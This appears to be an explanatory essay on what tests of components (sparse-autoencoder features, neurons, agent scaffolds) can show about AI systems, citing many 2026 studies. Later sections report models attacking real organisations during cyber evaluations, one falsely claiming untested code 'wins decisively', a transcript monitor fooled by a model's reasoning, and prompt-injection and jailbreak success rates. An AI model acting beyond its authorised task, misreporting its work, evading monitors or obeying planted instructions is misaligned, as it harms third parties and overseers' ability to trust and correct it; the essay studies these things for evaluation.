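If a company assumed that nobody had asked about weapons whenever the feature did not fire, it would be wrong 300 times in this sample. To reduce the chance of a weapons request to one in 100,000 when the feature does not fire, the feature would have to fire on about 99.9 percent of weapons requests, well above the averages that Tian and colleagues measured.

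Absorption makes a feature's misses systematic, so repeated failures to activate are weaker evidence than they would be if misses were random. Feature 6510 doesn't activate on "short" however often the word appears, so a hundred failures there provide no more evidence than one. If misses were random, a conversation with five separate requests would escape detection only 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). People who want to get past a monitor can also search for wording that it misses, and the 70 percent detection rate then no longer applies to their inputs.

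### Changing a feature

Seeing a feature fire doesn't show that the model uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens. Researchers usually change a feature by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream while the model generates text.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer". The unmodified model gave a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Judging by the label, strengthening the feature should have produced at least as many, but at the highest strength the disclaimers disappeared. At half that strength, the model replaced them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority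 of these answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner for a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B, where steering in the opposite direction replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we". The labels described when the features fire, but not what steering them would do.

The researchers also suppressed three Qwen features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed, but suppressing all three together produced sentences with placeholders in place of ingredients and tools. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the stream equally far in random directions. As with the name-movers and backups in GPT-2, removing these features one at a time can fail to reveal their importance. Their labels also give no reason to expect that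 a recipe would depend on them.

However, suppressing the three features together made the residual stream vector about one and a half times its usual length, so the model may never reach such states without intervention.

### SAEs with random parts

A good score means little if an SAE that has learned almost nothing can match it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting value. The table compares such baselines with normally trained SAEs.

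| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting firing from the label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

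In the mildest version of the partly random SAE, a direction could still turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. They present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. Anyone who reports that a feature has a convincing label should still show that features from a partly random SAE do worse.

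An experiment on artificial data gives more direct evidence, because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers by adding up, on average, 20 of 3,200 invented directions, some common and some very rare. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features. All four reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another type recovered only three directions. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features, and rare concepts, which include many dangerous ones, are the most likely to be missed.

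### Different dictionaries, different features

The three tests all take the feature as given, but which features exist depends on the researcher's choices, such as the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the next smaller SAE. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure".

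Other features in the larger SAEs combined several from the smaller ones, so a larger SAE's features aren't necessarily more basic. A small SAE might describe a blue square with one feature for blue and one for square. A larger one can have a separate feature for each pairing of colour and shape, which the sparsity penalty favours because only one feature has to fire. To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 features. The second SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given the labels of the pieces, a language model picked the original feature out of five candidates 73 percent of the time.

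Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations of the small model Pythia 160M, in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired up the features as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42 percent of the 32,768 features were shared. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of an SAE's features still appeared in no other.

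Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either nearly always or nearly never. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they fire. Labels of unstable features mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as labels of stable ones.

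The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. Two surveyors can likewise describe one field with different pairs of axes, such as north and east or north-east and north-west. For these features, a tester could find the same region again, but not any single direction in it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and argue that there is a correct list of features. They assume that every vector in the model is a sum of a few directions from one large, well-behaved set, and that all combinations occur. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must, for some input, use at least twice as many features. An SAE of limited size should therefore recover the most common true features, and a larger one should keep those and add more.

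Peng and colleagues checked this prediction on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had counterparts in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. Broad features that had split up in mid-sized SAEs sometimes returned in the largest. Peng and colleagues stress that the number of active features has to be suitable, which may explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. They have not yet tested the theory on the inner layers of a chatbot, and nearly a third of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs did not persist across all the larger sizes.

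Several features within a single dictionary can also have nearly the same effect, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. They found that dominant features had about 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. In one SAE for Pythia 160M, a feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" have similar decoder directions. Adding either direction to the stream usually raised the score of the same test word, "aim", by nearly the same amount. The two features look unrelated from their activations, since they fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but coincided only seven times. If a tester removes one shard and the effect continues in other sentences, that doesn't show that the model can do without the direction. The same problem affects anything researchers build out of features, including feature circuits.

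### Discovery without a complete list

Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features would let people verify claims such as "a model will never lie". A list that changes with the random seed and omits rare concepts can't support such claims, but many uses of SAEs don't require a full list.

*Position* (2025) separates tasks where the researcher already knows the concept from tasks where the goal is to discover one. SAEs have done badly on the first kind, where a linear probe or another simple method is often better. But researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, so the essay suggests using SAEs to look for unsuspected concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict patients' health.

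For this purpose, a feature only has to suggest something that people can check by other means. If a feature leads an auditor to notice that a hiring model marks down applicants who mention a disability, the auditor can confirm it by editing the applications, even if another SAE might have missed the feature or split it in three. Instability can even be useful, because training several SAEs finds more features than training one. Paulo and Belrose found clear labels for some of the features that appeared in only one run, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

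The checking is necessary because the partly random SAEs also produced features with attractive labels, such as words expressing kindness. With that check in place, the defence agrees with the calculation in the weapons example, where a firing feature is good evidence that something is there. Auditors of released models can therefore use features to find problems, but not to rule them out.

### Neurons as an alternative to features

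SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unusable, but that judgement may have been hasty. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features, a result that depends on two changes to the usual comparison.

Studies differ in which numbers they count as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the values of the block's neurons before the block mixes them into that vector, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a natural unit to study. No comparable operation acts on individual entries of the mixed vector. Haider and colleagues also used entries of a layer's output as neurons, so the overlap they measured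 may exaggerate how mixed MLP neurons are.

The other change was to score the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients, which closed the remaining gap. The task was subject-verb agreement. For instance, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated that preference.

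Neurons have two advantages as units to test. They are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error, and the list of neurons doesn't change when an autoencoder is retrained. But a neuron in a small circuit need not have a single meaning. Each of the 200 may have other functions in other sentences, and its label would have to pass the same three tests as a feature's label.

### Roles and fillers

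Neurons and features don't capture how concepts are arranged. If a model stored a sentence as the sum of its features, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same vector. Separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would distinguish the two sentences, but the model would need 200,000 such features to cover 20,000 words in ten positions.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models instead combine two smaller sets of vectors. *Fillers* are the elements, such as "cats", and *roles* are the positions, such as "subject". The vector for a whole input is

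W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a filler and r is its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a grid of numbers. W and b then turn the summed grid into an ordinary vector. Take (1, 0) for both "cats" and "subject", (0, 1) for both "dogs" and "object", and leave out the verb:

| Sentence | Sum of the words alone | Sum of the grids |
|---|---|---|
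| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | first row 1 0, second row 0 1 |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | first row 0 1, second row 1 0 |

The grids differ although the words are the same. With this scheme, 20,000 words and ten positions need only 20,010 vectors.

To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the formula match a network's own vectors as closely as possible. They then replaced the network's vectors with the formula's. If the network still gave the same answers, the formula had captured what the later layers use. They found this structure in all seven language models they examined. In GPT-OSS-20b, which they studied most closely, it held for arithmetic, logic, code and language, and behaviour stayed largely the same after the replacement.

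Edits also had the predicted effects. When the researchers moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula still worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when they fitted it without any such sentences.

The formula predicts the vector for a combination that nobody used in fitting it, which neither a feature's label nor a neuron's value does. Similarly, the specification of `dose` gives the right answer for a weight that nobody has tried. The formula is also a limited composition rule, since it combines a word and a position into a representation of both. But it covers only how the model represents an input, not how the rest of the network turns that vector into an answer. Somebody also has to specify the roles, which is easy for a subtraction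 or a short sentence, but nobody has a list of roles for an open-ended conversation.

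## Components of an agent scaffold

Unlike heads and features, the parts of an agent outside the network were written by people, who chose their names, inputs and outputs. The model only produces text, which the scaffold (many recent papers call it a harness) turns into actions, such as searching a database or sending an email.

### One request, step by step

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, use the example of a user who types "show me events in Munich next week". With a few invented details, an agent might handle the request like this:

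1. A *filter* checks that the message isn't too long and contains no attempt to override the agent's instructions.
2. *Memory* supplies what the agent stored earlier, for example that this user likes jazz. *Retrieval* looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents.
3. The scaffold joins all this to its standing instructions and a description of each *tool*, and sends the resulting text to the model.
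4. The model returns a request to call the tool `search_events` with the city "Munich" and next week's dates. If the scaffold has a *planner*, the model first writes a list of steps.
5. The scaffold runs `search_events` and adds the results to the text.
6. The *loop* sends the longer text back to the model, and continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, reduce any scaffold to three procedures. Let s be the state of the task, which includes the history, any files and the remaining budget. Procedure C builds the text that the model sees, U carries out the model's action and updates the state, and T decides when to stop. Until then, the agent repeats three steps:

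context = C(s)

action = a sample from the model's possible responses to that context

(observation, new s) = U(s, action)

Programmers wrote C and U, but the middle step depends on weights set by training. U can also call the model, for example to summarise a long history.

### Components that take ordinary unit tests

A tester can put ten invented events in a small database and check that `search_events` returns the three that take place in Munich next week. The tool has a boundary, a specification and a version history, and it runs without the model. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, list similar tests for other components:

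- Data written to memory should come back unchanged, and one user should not be able to read another's.
- A knowledge base should cope with empty queries, very long ones and special characters, and should return a document that someone has just added.
- The code that receives user input should handle injected instructions and incompatible formats.
- A weather tool should return plausible values for Munich.

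"Plausible" is a looser requirement than the one for `dose`, but a programmer can still turn it into a range of temperatures.

Some named components have no code of this kind. In the scaffold studied in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), the planner is a 295-character instruction to plan before each action. The instruction has a clear boundary but no output of its own. Only the model's response to it can be right or wrong, so testing the planner requires the model.

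### Traces and mocks

The model's responses vary from run to run, so a test that involves it may give different results each time. To deal with this, Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a mock that returns responses the tester wrote in advance. They also record a *trace* of each turn, with an entry for every operation, such as reading memory or calling a tool. Ordinary test code then compares the trace with the expected behaviour.

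In one test of an agent that helps drivers, a customer named John Doe gives a new phone number. The test passes if the trace contains a call that looks up the customer and a call that updates the record with exactly that number. The wording of the agent's reply doesn't matter, so a tester can translate the customer's message and run the same test in another language.

Another test uses mocked responses for the greeting and the vehicle check. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres on Monday, and the trace must show that the agent listed the free appointments and booked one for the right purpose.

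The team runs unit, integration and system tests in that order and stops at the first level that fails. Tests of the driver's assistant executed 135 of its 136 statements, and coverage was 96 percent when branches were also counted. These figures describe the scaffold's code and don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the tests exercised, because the weights contain no statements or branches to count. Kohl and colleagues found the tests useful for locating faults but have not compared teams that use them with teams that don't.

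### What a passed test says about the agent

A test with a mocked model shows what the scaffold does if the model responds as scripted. If the scripted response is a search for events in Munich, the test can pass even though the real model always searches for Berlin. Under the assume-guarantee rule, this test supports the scaffold's contract, but someone still has to show that the model satisfies the contract's assumption. Kohl and colleagues warn that a tester who mocks every interacting component learns little about how the components work together.

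A test with the real model samples its behaviour. If the agent books the right appointment in 95 percent of conversations, it will pass 20 independent tests in a row about 36 percent of the time, so 20 passes are weak evidence that it never books the wrong one.

Some scaffold code can be tested without assuming anything about the model. If the update tool accepts changes only to the logged-in customer's account, nothing the model writes can make it change another customer's record.

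### Five components in 32 combinations

Components that work separately can make an agent worse when a developer combines them. Liu tested this with five components, each a block of text in the prompt:

- *Planning* asks the model to plan its next step.
- *Tools* describes the commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- *Memory* asks it to keep track of confirmed facts.
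- *Structured reasoning* asks it to set out evidence, gaps and next steps.
- *Reflection* asks it to judge its progress after each result.

Five components give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the one with no components. Liu tested all of them with Llama 3.1 8B on the benchmarks HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematics problems. Liu also tested larger and smaller models, some with all 32 combinations and others with a selection. The full set of components did not clearly beat the best smaller set in any setting.

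The table shows HotpotQA scores, where 1 would be perfect. The "sum" row adds the four separate changes to the score for tools alone.

| Components | Llama 8B, average of ten runs | Llama 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools alone | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools and planning | 0.222 | 0.399 |
| Tools and memory | 0.227 | 0.412 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.193 | 0.441 |
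| Sum of the four changes | 0.158 | 0.536 |
| All five | 0.177 | 0.372 |

On GSM8K, the 8B model solved 43 percent of the problems with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but only 24 percent with all five components. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same on HotpotQA with tools alone (0.396) as with the full set (0.398). Liu tried only eight combinations with Haiku, once each.

Testing the components outside the agent could not have revealed this. The search tool returns the same articles whether or not the prompt also asks for a plan, and a paragraph of instructions cannot malfunction on its own. The scores change only when the model reads the blocks together. The reason is still unclear, but Liu hypothesizes that the blocks compete for the model's limited context.

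Adding one component at a time to the working agent is a better test, at least with the 8B model. Each addition lowers the score a little, and the sum of these losses roughly predicts the effect of adding the full set. The same procedure fails with the 70B model. Each of the four components improves the agent when added to tools, but adding all four improves it by only 0.003. Some of this shortfall may be chance, since Liu ran the larger model once, on 100 questions. Some overlap is also natural, because two components can help with the same question.

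Liu stresses how regular the effects are. A formula that gives each component a fixed effect, whatever else is present, explains 92 percent of the variation among the 8B model's 32 scores. But the presence or absence of tools alone accounts for about 86 percent, partly because the tools block contains the command for submitting an answer. The 92 percent is therefore much weaker evidence of regularity in the other four components. The fixed effects are also averages over complete agents, so Liu could not have obtained them by testing the components in isolation.

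Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, found better evidence that the effects of scaffold components add up. Using recordings of agents at work, they calculated how likely each of 12 models, in each of 12 scaffolds, was to take each recorded action. They tested whether the changes in these likelihoods from adding each of two components separately, summed together, predict the change from adding both. For recordings from a customer-service benchmark, the predicted and measured changes pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, the median was only 0.63.

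This composition rule for scaffolds is approximate, and it worked best for combining retrieval with planning. It predicts which actions become more likely at points in existing recordings, but not whether the agent will succeed or what it will do in situations not in the recordings.

### From a model's answers to an agent's actions

Safety tests often leave out the scaffold. The tester describes a situation and scores what the model says it would do. In one published item, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to a lethal danger or keep the child safe.

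Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's good questionnaire answers don't justify conclusions about an agent built on it. The inference assumes that behaviour stays the same despite four differences.

*Inputs.* A questionnaire states the moral problem in a few sentences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, for example, describe asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid replacement by a version with more safety training. A real agent in that position might receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and an email about tomorrow's upgrade, and would have to work out for itself what was at stake. Models often change their answers after trivial rewording, so a difference this large could easily change them too.

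*Outputs.* A questionnaire usually offers a few options, whereas an agent builds long sequences of small actions that may each look harmless. Tools also change what a model can do. In one cited experiment, a model with tools answered 27.3 percent of a set of questions about dates correctly, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9 percent correctly.

*Interactions.* An agent acts, sees the result and acts again, whereas a questionnaire ends after one answer. Attackers can exploit the repeated exchanges by making their requests gradually more harmful. One such method succeeded against GPT-4 in 56 percent of attempts.

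The internal processing component of a scaffold prompts the model to plan and supplies it with memories. On a number puzzle, a scaffold that organised the model's reasoning raised its success rate from about 7 to 74 percent.

Several of these results concern ability, not safety. In the experiments most relevant to the argument, models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. Even these experiments don't show that questionnaire answers are worthless. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful if people who score high tend to behave in an extraverted way, and a safety questionnaire could likewise identify the models that make safer agents. Finding out would require giving many models the questionnaire and also testing them as agents.

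Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. They accept that questionnaires may be valid for models used only in chat. They also accept that questionnaires could be shown to be useful, for example by detecting models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that the format of tool descriptions in a prompt pushes the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with refusal. Steering the activity back made the model refuse harmful requests more often. Measurements along that direction in ordinary chats may therefore be a poor guide to the same model when it has tools.

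*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) directly measured the difference in safety between model and agent. PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request in response to the target's replies, succeeded on 2 percent of requests to GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38 to 60 percent when the same model ran in scaffolds for scientific work. In the study's other conditions, some scaffolds made no difference or made the model safer.

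The choice of model can still matter more than the choice of scaffold. *ClawSafety* (2026) planted malicious instructions in the files, emails and web pages that agents read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed them in 40.0 percent of cases in one scaffold and 48.6 percent in another, while the next safest model followed them in 55.0 percent of cases in the first scaffold. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* that tests of a model can inform the evaluation of an agent but cannot establish how every agent that uses the model will behave. They point out that an honest model may falsely report that everything passed if the scaffold drops a failed check when it summarises the history.

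### The same model in different scaffolds

The scaffold's measured effect on scores differs widely between published comparisons. On the programming tasks of SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which covers long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 percent in Claude Code and 69.8 percent in Codex, but GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point. On the 36 AI research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), changing the scaffold moved no model's best-of-three score by more than 0.035.

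Many of these comparisons ran each pairing of model and scaffold only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite a study in which the scores from ten runs of the same agent differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard programming tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13 percent, both when they switched scaffolds and when they reran the same agent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were reliably smaller than 5 points.

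The exceptions depended on which model was paired with which scaffold. The scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above one of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its lower score with Qwen coincided with responses that hit the length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. A model that writes long responses and a scaffold that doesn't continue them may each do well in other pairings.

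Wang and colleagues, whose tasks were medical, separated such effects by running five models in five scaffolds, three times each, and dividing every score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + variation between runs

The interaction is the amount by which a particular pairing of model and scaffold raises or lowers the score beyond their separate effects. Together, the scaffold effect and the interaction accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. No scaffold was best for all models and tasks.

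Scaffolds matter more when resources are short. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a coding agent room for only 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and intervening when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Stronger models generally gain less from an elaborate scaffold, though *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the gain does not shrink steadily as models get stronger. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised scaffold that lifted an 8B model above a 32B model on HotpotQA, but shows that such optimisation can raise an agent's average score while leaving it less able to solve harder problems.

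### A false statement and an open connection

In 2026, Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden on a simulated machine. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look.

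The mismatch between the prompt and the network settings resembles the one between the functions that used pounds and kilograms. The prompt's statement about the internet would have been true in a sealed environment, and an accurate prompt could have told the model which real systems were off limits. An integration test that tried to reach an outside address from inside the exercise would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) lists checking every route to the internet among the precautions that could have helped. It judges the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

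In September, Anthropic revised that judgement. It still named the configuration error as the immediate cause, but concluded that the error had also exposed a failure in the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

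Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the run. Testing the model only on isolated outputs would therefore have overestimated its judgement during the run.

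The tests before release had not revealed the problem either. None had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later simulated such a task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated tester is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Also, the models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct this time.

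Anthropic then checked whether a monitor that reads transcripts afterward would have caught the original attacks. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's, because it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions. A monitor's detection rate on one model may therefore not hold for another.

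## Which claims about a system tests of its parts can support

How much a test of a part can support depends on how much the claim about the system says. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and its developers want to make a claim about whether it stays within its authority. They could make any of four:

- *Mechanism.* A certain feature in the model helps the agent stop when a refund needs a manager's approval.
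- *Bounded domain.* For every order number and every amount up to $10,000, entered in a fixed form, the agent refunds no more than the customer paid.
- *Rate.* On requests like last month's, the agent exceeds its authority less than once in 1,000.
- *Never.* The agent doesn't exceed its authority, whatever anyone writes to it.

### What each claim needs besides the test

To claim that a feature is part of a model's mechanism, researchers must show that the running model uses it and that their method wouldn't have found such a feature anywhere they looked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. Without a correction for the number of brain regions tested, the analysis found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Probes,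 sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so running the same method on such a network is a useful control.

An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that contribute more to the song. Researchers can guard against misreading such results by stating what operation the part performs and predicting what else should change. Gao and colleagues did this with their bracket-counting circuit and correctly predicted two kinds of mistake in the complete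 model.

A claim about how a system behaves throughout a bounded domain needs a chain of proved contracts, in which each part's guaranteed outputs meet the next part's input assumptions. Something must also keep the deployed system inside that domain. The verification tool CoVeNN completed such a chain for a 110-layer image network. Ladner and Althoff had proofs for single layers of GPT-2 but could not link them.

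To estimate how often a system does something from tests of its parts, testers need a representative sample of inputs and must know how often the system uses each part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example. (A system card, which developers publish with a model, describes their tests of it. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards.) When a classifier detects a risk of cyberattacks, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1.

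In one test, an automated attacker planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read while coding. None of these attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests, and 9.77 percent of the attacks on it succeeded. Combining the two gives

0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%

The measured rate for the complete system was 9.26 percent, but a test of the new model alone would have given a rate of zero. A safeguard against one danger in effect exposed the system to another, because it passed requests to a model that was easier to deceive. The 369 requests are also not a random sample, since the classifier chose which ones Fable 5.1 would answer.

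When a stronger attacker tried the same 40 scenarios, the success rate rose to 56.87 percent, and every success again came through Opus 4.8. The rate measured against one attacker is therefore a poor guide to the rate against another.

The rate of a behavior can differ between tests and ordinary use even without an attacker. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved the success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the rate substantially in the other.

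Proving that a system will never behave in a certain way requires an account of every route by which any input could lead to that behaviour, and nobody has one for a language model. Testing can't replace that account, because it only puts a limit on how often errors occur. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 runs without a mistake, the rate could still be 0.03 percent, or 300 errors in a million runs.

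But one run can refute the claim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. The result refutes the claim that Mythos 5 never acts outside its authorised task, but not the same claim about a product with those safeguards on.

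Developers can support some narrower "never" claims by taking the decision away from the model, for example with a payment service that rejects any refund larger than the original payment.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's recent system cards include white-box evidence, which comes from a model's internal activity instead of its output. *Section 4b* of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card describes an automated pipeline that picked out sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and evaluation awareness, and monitored them in samples of training transcripts. *Section 4a* reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active when the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals.

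Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the next model in the series, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions broke the rules. But when Anthropic announced the model, it based its claim that misaligned behaviour was low on the automated alignment assessment, which tests behaviour.

The card for Mythos 5.1 describes the method in more detail. A *natural language autoencoder* is a trained system that describes in words the model's activity at one token. An AI investigator read these descriptions alongside transcripts, looking for places where the internal activity differed from what the model wrote or went beyond its behaviour. Another copy of Claude grouped the findings into ten patterns, which people then reviewed.

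In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its test runs. The transcript alone shows that the report was false, because the model had no way to run code in that session. The internal evidence also shows that the model wasn't confused, since the internal descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another case, the model gave good emotional support to a simulated user over many simulated months, while the internal descriptions referred to a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned.

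Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. The analysis could hardly have supported a stronger conclusion, because the activity came from an early version of the model and the transcripts had already been flagged by behavioural monitoring, so the analysis couldn't establish how common the patterns were elsewhere. The descriptions can also be wrong, as feature labels can.

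The assessment relied mostly on behavioural tests. The main audit ran about 4,100 investigations of the model and found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught those incidents and its own evaluations had not.

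Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Here white-box evidence serves instead to check the behavioural audit itself. A judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant this awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

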